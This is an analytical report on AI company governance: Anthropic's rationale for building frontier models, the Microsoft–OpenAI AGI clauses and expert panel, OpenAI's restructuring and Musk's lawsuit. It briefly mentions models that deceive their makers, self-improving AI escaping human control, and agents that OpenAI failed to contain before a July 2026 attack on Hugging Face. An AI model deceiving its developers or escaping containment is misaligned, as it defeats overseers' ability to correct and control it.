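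### Building at the frontier, and "not a safe AI company"

*Core views on AI safety* gives Anthropic's fullest explanation of why it builds technology it believes could be dangerous. Some dangers, such as a model that deceives its makers, may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers cannot study them in small models. Some safety methods work only on large models. If advanced AI turns out to be very dangerous, convincing governments will require strong evidence, which Anthropic expected could come only from large models. The company has also argued that a commercially successful laboratory can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices.

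The founders saw a risk that their research would "accelerate the deployment of dangerous technologies". They said they generally did not publish work on making models more capable. They had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and held back its release until the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would continue in this way and release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later described Claude 3 Opus and its successors as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. The 2023 essay doesn't promise to stay behind, so the accusation depends on what people remember being told. But the essay's argument supports working near the frontier much better than it supports leading, because safety researchers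 need a very capable model but not necessarily the most capable one.

On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which reads in part, "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and they accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

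The signatories disagree widely about AI. They include Nate Soares, whose institute has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants development to go faster. Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on contracts, also signed. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes the organiser, Dan Hendrycks, on "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Verdon and Soares presumably mean different things by safety, so the number of signatories is better evidence that they distrust Anthropic than that they agree on what it should do.

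The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presented the statement as a challenge to the gap between Anthropic's branding and its conduct. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports the statement's charge that Anthropic warns about self-improvement while presenting it to investors as an advantage. Anthropic did weaken its promise to pause, but the statement's word "quietly" is unfair because Anthropic published the new policy.

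The remaining charge is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found a leaked bill drafted by the company stronger than a comparable proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it might be no better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He concluded that Anthropic could be the best of the available alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". The statement does not compare Anthropic with its rivals on safety, so its signatories could agree that it may be the best alternative without withdrawing their names.

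Twelve days after the statement appeared, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company had taken a costly step on its own nine months after dropping its commitment to do so. But pausing general release does not by itself stop a company from training new models or using them in its own research, where the acceleration that Anthropic had warned investors about would occur.

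## 2023: AGI measured by investors' profits

In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on a test for AGI that depended partly on how much money a model could make. Anthropic, by contrast, tied its safety duties to its models' capabilities.

Microsoft and OpenAI had started negotiating in the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That April, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had written in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers, and Microsoft later became the more powerful company. Nadella later testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", since it could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers.

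In January 2023 Microsoft committed another $10 billion, bringing its total to about $13 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Much of the new investment was computing power on Azure. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft would receive nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until it reached a cap. Microsoft also gained exclusive rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology and the right to place 20 of its engineers inside OpenAI during the first three years, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, acknowledged in court that this would make one in ten engineers at OpenAI a Microsoft employee.

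### The AGI terms

The companies also changed the AGI clause but did not announce the new terms. Most of what outsiders know comes from two press accounts. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 on documents that OpenAI had given its investors, and Steven Levy described the clause in WIRED in July 2025.

According to Levy, OpenAI's board could determine that the company had built AGI, still as defined in the Charter. OpenAI could also determine that it had built "sufficient AGI", a system able to generate the roughly $100 billion in profits owed to investors. Microsoft could dispute a determination of sufficient AGI only on reasonable grounds. The last part of the clause barred Microsoft from building AGI itself.

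Under the "reasonable grounds" wording, Microsoft presumably could not have rejected a finding just because it would cost the company money. It would have needed an objection that a fair-minded person could share, for example that OpenAI's sales forecast ignored cheaper competitors. A board finding of AGI under the Charter definition was not subject to this check.

The profit test required systems with the "ability to generate" $100 billion in profits, in The Information's wording, which Willison quotes. OpenAI did not have to earn the money first, although people often summarise the terms that way. The test was also an addition to the older definition, not a replacement for it. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the report as requiring systems that outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and can also produce the returns.

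Accounts differ on what Microsoft would have lost, and when. According to GeekWire and a June 2025 article in The Information, a declaration of AGI by the board was enough to cut off Microsoft's access. But Steven Molo, a lawyer for Elon Musk, told the court in 2026 that the 2023 agreement had widened Microsoft's access to include AGI. The Decoder cites a source who claimed that Microsoft would get anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI.

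These accounts would mostly fit together if Microsoft kept its rights to an AGI system until OpenAI showed that the system was sufficient AGI. A board declaration would then have started the process without ending any of Microsoft's rights. This is an inference, but it would explain why the companies wanted a profit test in addition to the Charter definition.

### The bar on Microsoft's own research

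Microsoft's promise not to build AGI took effect immediately and did not depend on the declaration. In March 2024 the company hired Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, to run its consumer AI products. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that he could not pursue AGI research there, and that the OpenAI deal also limited how large a model Microsoft could train by capping computing power.

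The ceiling was much more practical than the ban on AGI research. Engineers can count the calculations in a training run, so Microsoft could tell whether it was complying without deciding what counted as general intelligence. But the ceiling was also crude, because it limited the computation used to train a model regardless of the model's abilities.

The ban made a declaration more dangerous for Microsoft. A company that loses its supplier can normally start making the product itself, but Microsoft would have had to begin from models below the ceiling. Depending on how long the ban lasted, it might still have applied after Microsoft lost access. Nadella's worry about becoming IBM was therefore reasonable, although he accepted the terms.

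### Where the $100 billion came from

The $100 billion was, according to The Information, "the maximum total profits to which [OpenAI's] earliest investors, including Microsoft, are entitled", rather than an estimate of what AGI would be worth. OpenAI had limited its investors' returns since 2019, so the lawyers could calculate the total by adding up the limits.

Most of the total belonged to Microsoft. In a January 2023 memo to the board, its president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion Microsoft would have invested. According to Luciano-Adams, the contract's term for this figure is the "target redemption amount". The $92 billion can be reconstructed from the caps on Microsoft's earlier investments.

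| Investment | Amount | Highest return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | About 7 |

The $60 billion for 2023 is $92 billion minus the two earlier caps. It is exactly six times the investment, the same multiple as in 2021, which suggests that the reconstruction is right.

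If the total was exactly $100 billion, that leaves about $8 billion for the other early investors. They had invested less than $180 million by mid-2019, and could have received up to $18 billion at 100 times their money. The total would then be closer to $110 billion, which still fits "about $100 billion".

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, gave a larger figure at the trial. He said that OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to repay all its investors under the 2023 agreement. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the $275 billion also covered later investors and employees, while the AGI test counted only the earliest investors. If so, OpenAI could have had sufficient AGI while still far from paying everyone else.

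Schizer explained that the nonprofit, one of those still waiting, had its own target of $6.08 billion, 100 times the value OpenAI had assigned to the intellectual property the nonprofit contributed ($60.8 million). The nonprofit's target was about 2% of the $275 billion, while Microsoft's was 33%. Because excess profits were paid last, a system could have qualified as sufficient AGI without earning the nonprofit any of them.

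The word "generate" was ambiguous. The test could have required $100 billion in total profits, or enough profits to pay early investors $100 billion. The second reading would have roughly doubled the threshold. For example, if Microsoft received a little under half of OpenAI's profits, OpenAI would have to make more than $184 billion for Microsoft to collect $92 billion. The quoted wording also sets no time limit, so a system that made $5 billion a year would generate $100 billion in 20 years if no better system replaced it first.

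### A target that grew by 20% a year

A footnote in Smith's memo showed Microsoft's target rising by 20% a year from 2025. Luciano-Adams reports that the target was also adjusted for inflation, and that the increases would continue until Microsoft had received the full amount. At trial Molo pointed out that the 20% increases alone would more than double the $92 billion in less than four years.

Four increases of 20% multiply the original figure by about 2.07 (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2), which supports his claim. The table leaves out inflation and assumes that OpenAI had not yet paid Microsoft any of its target. The last column shows how a $100 billion AGI threshold would grow at the same rate.

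| Yearly increases | Microsoft's target | AGI threshold, if it also rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | $92 billion | $100 billion |
| 1 | $110 billion | $120 billion |
| 2 | $132 billion | $144 billion |
| 3 | $159 billion | $173 billion |
| 4 | $191 billion | $207 billion |

No public document shows whether the threshold would have risen. The best evidence that it would have is The Information's wording, which defines the test by what the earliest investors "are entitled" to receive and gives $100 billion only as the sum of those entitlements. If the contract used the same definition, the threshold grew whenever Microsoft's entitlement did. Even if the other early investors' share stayed fixed, four increases would have taken the total to nearly $200 billion. The contract could equally have fixed the amount at its 2023 level, and then the increases would have affected only what Microsoft was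 paid.

The Decoder reports that in late 2024 OpenAI did not expect to make an annual profit until 2029. A rising threshold would have increased four times by then, doubling the profit needed for AGI before OpenAI made any. A model that met the threshold in 2025 might therefore not have met it in 2029, even with the same capabilities.

Schizer pointed out that the increases would also have cost the nonprofit money, because they came out of the excess it was due. If OpenAI had eventually paid out $500 billion and the targets had totaled $275 billion, $225 billion would have been left for the nonprofit. If every investor's target had risen by 20% four times, the targets would have totaled about $570 billion, leaving nothing for the nonprofit.

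Nadella defended the return as payment for risk. He told Molo to write "zero" or "negative" beside the $92 billion, and Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) quotes him saying the investments "worked out well because we took the risk". He was right that Microsoft could have lost everything, and that risk explains why it deserved a large return. But the risk has little to do with why the size of that return should help decide whether a machine is AGI.

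### Was profit a sensible test?

The profit test did solve a problem for Microsoft. Without it, OpenAI's board could have accepted $10 billion and declared AGI a month later after a promising demonstration. Few investors would put in that much money on those terms. With the test, Microsoft could lose its rights only if OpenAI built a system valuable enough to have repaid it, and OpenAI could raise money it probably would not have got otherwise.

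Disputes about profit are also easier to settle than disputes about general intelligence. The test required a forecast, but courts and banks routinely assess profit forecasts, for example when a company sues over income lost to a broken contract. A judge could compare OpenAI's projections with its prices, costs and orders, but would have no similar way to decide whether a model outperformed humans at "most" work.

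The $100 billion threshold may have been low for AGI in the Charter's sense. A machine that outperformed people at most paid work would compete for tens of trillions of dollars in yearly wages worldwide, and its owner could make $100 billion from a tiny fraction of that. On this view, the profit test guarded against exaggerated claims, and any real AGI would have passed it easily.

A system could meet the Charter definition of AGI in full and still fail the profit test. This problem is more serious than the usual complaint. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* sums up that complaint in its headline, which is slightly unfair because the Charter definition remained and a profitable but limited product would not have qualified.

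Competition could make the profit test difficult to meet by driving down prices, and so could OpenAI's own mission. If the board thought a system was too dangerous to release, or OpenAI decided to give it away, OpenAI would have had to show how much profit a system it wasn't selling could make. The nonprofit was most likely to need its right to keep AGI from investors in these cases, and the profit test made that right harder to use.

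The threshold also depended on how OpenAI had raised its money. If Microsoft had stopped investing after its first $1 billion, its cap would have been $20 billion, and the early investors' total would have been at most about $38 billion. The same model might then have qualified as sufficient AGI with less than half the profit. The contract's test for "sufficient" AGI was therefore a condition for repaying investors, since no theory of intelligence would make a machine's status depend on the size of its developer's last funding round.

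### The board's power in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, ten months after Microsoft's investment, four of the directors who could declare AGI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on the grounds that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They did not consult Microsoft, which had no seat on the board. According to GeekWire's account of the court files, Mira Murati, whom they had chosen as interim chief executive, warned Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news.

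Under the contract, the directors could have declared AGI just as abruptly. The events that followed are the best available evidence of how far they could have used that power in practice.

By the next evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the stakes OpenAI had promised them. On Sunday Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire them. Toner testified in 2026 that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors, because it made the employees' threat to leave together much more believable. Their departure would have left the board without the staff to pursue OpenAI's mission.

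Altman was back by Tuesday night. Before his return, he had messaged Nadella to ask about possible directors, and Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had rejected some of them. Nadella later testified that he had objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and that OpenAI could have ignored his objections. The new board consisted of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Toner and McCauley left. In *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, Meyer (2023) thought this outcome suited Microsoft very well.

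Microsoft could have responded to a declaration of AGI in much the same way. It supplied the computers OpenAI used to train its models, had a licence to the existing models, and could afford to hire the people who knew how to build the next ones. Nadella told the court that Microsoft would not have lost its position in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed. "We have agency," he said, according to Courthouse News. The ban on building AGI would in theory have limited what the new subsidiary could do, but with no employees, OpenAI would have had to enforce it against its main supplier.

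The directors also knew too little about OpenAI's models to make a convincing declaration of AGI. Toner and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Altman said in his defence that the board had discussed a chat product for months and that the release was only a "research preview" of existing technology. Even so, directors who could miss a major release would have depended on the company's managers for evidence that a model was AGI. Declaring sufficient AGI would have been even harder, since OpenAI's 2023 revenue was $2 billion and Microsoft would have had good reason to doubt a forecast of $100 billion in profit.

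The comparison has limits, since the directors lost in November mainly because the staff sided with Altman. If Altman and most of the researchers had wanted to declare AGI, Microsoft could not have turned them against the board by offering them jobs, and the threat to declare it would have been much stronger. The crisis therefore did the most damage to the board's power to declare AGI when independent directors disagreed with management about what was good for humanity, which was the situation that seemed to require a nonprofit board. It did much less to stop management from using a declaration as a bargaining tool.

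Microsoft's later behaviour supports this. Its executives had helped choose OpenAI's new directors, yet Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft still worried about a premature declaration of AGI. In February 2025, Nadella said that a company awarding itself an AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In March, OpenAI wrote that it no longer expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, which made it harder to decide when a board should declare it. In August, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. The board nevertheless kept sole power to declare AGI until October 2025, when the companies agreed that an expert panel would have to verify any declaration.

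## 2025: the restructured OpenAI and the expert panel

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would instead "pursue charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science". In May 2025, under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. It also made clear that it would remove the caps on investors' returns, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). *OpenAI has an AGI problem* recounts that OpenAI still needed Microsoft's consent and stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not convert by the end of the year.

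In return for consenting to the conversion, Microsoft wanted rights that would continue after AGI, because OpenAI's board could still declare AGI and Microsoft might then lose access to later models. OpenAI could hint at an early declaration, and Microsoft could withhold its consent, but neither threat was easy to carry out. A doubtful declaration would probably have ended in court and delayed the conversion past the deadline, while blocking the conversion would have damaged Microsoft's own $13 billion investment.

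### The unpublished "Five Levels" paper

The AGI clause may also have affected what OpenAI published. WIRED reported in June 2025 that OpenAI researchers had drafted a paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", the year before, but the company had not released it. Some of the magazine's sources thought the paper could make it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later. One said OpenAI's leaders had cited the relationship with Microsoft as a reason for not releasing it, and another said the problem was its technical quality. OpenAI called the paper an early attempt at terminology, not scientific research.

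OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale in July 2024. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) describes the scale based on Bloomberg's report and a spokesperson's account. The levels may have been worded differently in the draft paper.

| Level | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hold a conversation, like the chatbots of 2024 |
| 2 | Solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate who has no tools |
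| 3 | Take actions as an agent |
| 4 | Help with invention |
| 5 | Do the work of an entire organisation |

Executives told staff that OpenAI was at level 1 and close to level 2. Goldman pointed out that AGI does not appear on the scale. It could be level 5, level 4 or some higher level that OpenAI had not listed.

A research scale has no contractual force, but Microsoft's lawyers could have cited it as OpenAI's own view of how advanced a model was. Suppose OpenAI had published the scale and later declared AGI with a model at level 4. The board might have had good evidence that the model outperformed people at most paid work, which was all the Charter definition required. Microsoft could have replied that the declaration was too early because OpenAI's own researchers recognised a higher level. OpenAI would have answered that the contract did not mention organisations, and a judge might well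 have agreed. But Microsoft needed only reasonable grounds to dispute a finding of "sufficient AGI", the profit-based test in the 2023 agreement, and OpenAI's paper could have helped provide them.

The scale would also have been hard to use as evidence because its levels describe different uses of AI as much as different degrees of ability. An agent that can book a trip may reason less well than a chatbot that can't act. Two experts could therefore both cite OpenAI's scale and put the same model on different levels.

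### The agreement of 28 October 2025

Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025, the day OpenAI completed its restructuring. Microsoft held about 27% of the new public benefit corporation (PBC), a stake worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI (2025) set out the main terms, but the companies did not publish the contract.

| Right | When it ends | Effect of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | After 2032 | None; the licence includes models developed after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails" |
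| Microsoft's rights to research methods | After 2030, or earlier if the panel verifies AGI | Verification ends them |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's licence and of Azure as host of OpenAI's API | "Until" AGI | AGI ends it |
| Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verifies AGI; no other date announced | Verification ends it |
| Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI, alone or with others | No end date announced | Before a declaration, compute thresholds limit models that use OpenAI's intellectual property |

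An API lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Exclusivity meant that customers could use OpenAI's models this way only through Microsoft's Azure cloud, except for American national security customers. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

If the panel had verified AGI on 1 July 2028, Microsoft could have kept using and selling OpenAI's models, including the AGI itself once it was a product, for another four and a half years. It would have lost the research methods two and a half years early, along with its exclusivity and its share of revenue. Under the old clause, it might have lost the new model altogether. Under the new terms, AGI would have affected Microsoft's earnings and number of competitors much more than which products it could sell.

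Models that OpenAI kept to itself were an exception. The agreement counted models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as research, so Microsoft would have lost its rights to them once the expert panel verified AGI. If OpenAI had built an AGI and used it only to design better models, Microsoft might have had to wait for whatever OpenAI chose to release.

The new agreement allowed Microsoft to build AGI, which the earlier one had banned. The compute thresholds still limited the size of the models Microsoft could train with OpenAI's intellectual property, but OpenAI described them as much higher than the computing used for the leading models of the time. They would have restricted Microsoft only if it tried to use OpenAI's work to overtake OpenAI.

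The announcement tied three terms to AGI but worded the end point of each differently. Exclusivity lasted "until" AGI, the compute thresholds applied until OpenAI declared AGI, and the revenue share continued until the panel verified it. If OpenAI had declared AGI in March and the panel had not agreed until December, Microsoft could have trained larger models from March while still collecting its revenue share. A weak declaration was therefore risky for OpenAI, because it could have released Microsoft from the thresholds before anyone had verified the claim. The announcement does not make clear whether exclusivity would have ended in March or December.

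### What the panel was to do

The panel's job was to check any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. The announcement gave the panel no power to examine a model on its own initiative or at Microsoft's request. If OpenAI had built AGI and not declared it, Microsoft would have kept its research rights through 2030 and continued to receive its share of revenue. OpenAI would usually have had a financial reason to declare AGI, since verification would have ended the revenue share. But it might have preferred to stay quiet if a declaration would have alarmed regulators or the public.

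The companies did not say who would sit on the panel or how they would choose the members, as *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* noted at the time. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found it also unclear how verification would work and which definition the panel would apply. The announcement did not mention a standard of proof, a deadline or an appeal.

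These details could have decided the result. Commercial contracts often send technical disputes, such as the value of a company's shares, to an outside expert. Such contracts normally have a third party appoint the expert if the two sides can't agree, and specify whether the expert's decision is final. Without similar rules, Microsoft could have delayed verification by rejecting every candidate, and the losing company could have taken the same argument to court. If the panel had rejected a declaration and the contract set no waiting period, OpenAI could have tried again with its next model a few months later. The contract is private and may cover all of this.

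Finding suitable members would also have been difficult. A panel applying the Charter definition would have needed people who could test an unreleased model and people who could measure what share of paid work it did better than humans. Many of the best-qualified researchers work for an AI company, own shares in one or have recently left one.

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that Sam Altman and Satya Nadella had no shared definition or timeline for AGI when they discussed the deal on a podcast. Another Decoder article, *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin*, complained that the companies with most at stake were still "the ones making the call". That goes slightly too far, since OpenAI had given up its sole power to decide. But a panel chosen by two companies is mainly independent of either one acting alone, and nobody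 on it would have represented the public if both companies had wanted the same answer.

### A definition that was "unchanged"

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's rival in cloud computing. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement the same day that their own relationship had not changed. The statement included the line "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" (OpenAI, 2026).

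This is puzzling because the restructuring had removed the basis for the "sufficient AGI" test. The test's figure of about $100 billion was the most that the earliest investors could receive. After October 2025 there was no maximum, because all stockholders held what OpenAI calls "the same type of traditional stock".

"Unchanged" makes most sense as a comparison with October 2025. The statement opens with an assurance that the day's announcements changed none of the terms the companies described that month. The process for determining AGI can't have stayed the same since 2023, because there was no panel then. If this reading is right, "unchanged" is no evidence that the profit test survived the restructuring.

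The companies may have dropped the profit test in October and kept the 2019 contract's wording, which closely follows the Charter definition. The panel could now protect Microsoft from an exaggerated claim by OpenAI's board, as the profit test had done. If they did drop the test, both companies could truthfully have said that the definition of AGI had not changed, because "sufficient AGI" had always been an additional test.

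The contract could also have kept the $100 billion figure without its original rationale. OpenAI can forecast profits whether or not its investors have caps, and parties sometimes leave a figure in a contract after the reason for it has gone. The October announcement doesn't mention profits, but it also doesn't specify the panel's field of expertise. The lawyers may also have written a new definition in October 2025, and the February statement may have referred to that one.

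The companies most likely dropped the profit test and kept the 2019 wording, because this explanation requires the fewest unreported changes and gives the panel an obvious purpose. This is still a guess without seeing the contract. The question lost most of its practical importance in April 2026, when the companies removed AGI from the revenue terms.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to advise on the finances. The Delaware Department of Justice described the beneficiaries she represents in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, each agreed not to object to the restructuring, on nearly identical conditions.

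OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. It holds a special class of shares, Class N, which carries most of its power over the PBC.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Appointing the PBC's directors | The Foundation alone |
| Removing them | The Foundation, or two-thirds of stockholders, who can remove no more than a third of the board in a year |
| Changing the mission or selling the company | The PBC, with the Foundation's written approval and 21 days' notice to the attorneys general |
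| Releasing a model | The PBC, but the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop it |
| Ordinary business | The PBC |

Not For Private Gain raised the concern that stockholders could use their removal power against directors who cared too much about the mission. This would be hard at present. The Foundation owns 26% of the stock, so without its support, about 90% of the other holders' votes would be needed to reach the two-thirds required to remove a director. New share issues could make removal easier by reducing the Foundation's percentage.

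The mission takes full priority only on "safety and security issues", where the memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General bars directors from considering stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. In ordinary business, the directors can balance the mission against profit as other PBCs do. They would have to ignore revenue when deciding whether to release a model that might help someone build a weapon, but they might be free to consider it when deciding whether to lobby against a safety law. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the priority did not explicitly cover lobbying.

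Delaware's announcement describes the PBC as "using the principles" in the Charter to carry out its mission. This is stronger evidence that OpenAI must follow the Charter than California's requirement to publish it. But the PBC's certificate of incorporation does not include the stop-and-assist clause, and Not For Private Gain argued that the clause could not legally bind the company unless the certificate included it.

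Unlike most of the Charter, the memorandum is an enforceable agreement. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. But the Foundation can weaken its own position. Its board may give up the Class N shares, and it may also consent to reduce their rights if it gives notice first.

### What the nonprofit gave up

The attorneys general did not preserve the nonprofit's special claim on AGI. Altman had told the United States Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft's earlier licence was consistent with that promise because it excluded AGI, so OpenAI could build AGI without ever having to sell it. The new licence included models developed after AGI. The Foundation can still stop a release on safety grounds, but it has no general right to decide what AGI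 is for. Not For Private Gain called this "a poignant loss" but recognised that such a right would have been hard to combine with a public share sale.

The Foundation also exchanged its claim on excess profits for its 26% of the ordinary stock. Whether this leaves the Foundation better off depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. The comparison below assumes that investors' targets would have stayed at $275 billion, the total an expert witness for Elon Musk gave for the 2023 agreement, and that the nonprofit would have received nothing until OpenAI had met them. It leaves out later investors, the yearly increases in the targets and any future reduction in the Foundation's percentage.

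| Total OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $372 billion | $97 billion | $97 billion |
| $1 trillion | $725 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation does better with stock if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, and far worse if it builds the kind of AGI that the profit caps were designed for. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, put the loss in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That estimate is plausible if one expects enormous profits, but a charity that doubted it would ever receive profits above the caps could reasonably have preferred the stock. Higher caps would make the stock look better, because OpenAI would have had to earn more before the nonprofit received anything.

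OpenAI also gave the Foundation a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. It has not published enough detail for outsiders to value the warrant. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would encourage the Foundation to favour speed over caution. But OpenAI says the number of new shares depends on the share price when the warrant expires. This weakens the incentive to rush, because a rushed release that caused a disaster in year five could make the warrant worthless.

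### Two boards, mostly the same people

At first every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI said this would "avoid fragmented governance". It also meant that the Foundation's directors were mostly reviewing their own decisions when they oversaw the PBC. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

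Kolter partly answered this when he testified in Musk's lawsuit the following May. He said that the safety committee had formally requested delays to models twice, that its requests for information had delayed others, and that nobody had resisted. He did not say when the delays happened or what had worried the committee. Because the committee existed before the restructuring, the delays may not show that the new structure works. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, the chair of both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

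California required that, within a year, at least one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI added two bank executives to both boards in July 2026. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, to the Foundation's board alone. Christiano would not count if "current" meant already on the board in October 2025, but Delaware asked only for a total of two directors who served solely on the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review from October 2026, accepted that the appointment met the requirement but objected that nine of the eleven directors still served on both boards.

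The same review accused OpenAI of removing safety from its mission during the restructuring, but only the mission line in its tax return changed, not its legal mission. The review's concerns about conflicts of interest are more substantial. It points out that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the agreement with California, and that Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras.

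In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 commitments. It rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting another eight. It considered three potentially breached: putting the mission first on safety, giving the Foundation enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The ratings rely heavily on presumption because so little is public. For example, OpenAI has not disclosed how it defines a safety and security issue, so outsiders can't tell which decisions the committee must approve.

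The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed the same problem. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, but nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures to contain the agents. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the PBC.

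OpenAI says its structure has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". But Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wrote that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The memorandum requires OpenAI to publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. OpenAI had not yet published the first one when Not For Private Gain completed its review.

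## 2024 to 2026: Musk's lawsuits over OpenAI's mission

Elon Musk tried to have a court impose the commitments that the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI by negotiation. His two lawsuits are the only attempt so far to give the founding texts legal force at trial. He had left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and had run a competitor, xAI, since 2023.

### The claim that GPT-4 was AGI

On 29 February 2024, Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in San Francisco. In *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), he argued that he, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" in 2015 that OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AGI for humanity, and would share its technology openly unless safety required otherwise. He accused OpenAI of breaking the agreement in 2023 by keeping GPT-4's design secret and licensing the model to Microsoft.

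Musk argued that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence, which covered only pre-AGI technology. Part of his evidence was that GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam for American lawyers and the 99th on a verbal test for graduate school applicants, and had got 77% on an advanced exam for sommeliers. He also quoted "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 paper in which Microsoft's own researchers tested GPT-4 on problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. They wrote that it "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

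Musk described AGI as a machine with "intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". Microsoft's 2019 contract, which was still secret at the time, closely followed the stricter Charter definition, and the evidence fell well short of the contract's definition. A model can pass the bar exam without being able to run a client's case. A licence that excludes AGI also doesn't obviously exclude an incomplete version of it.

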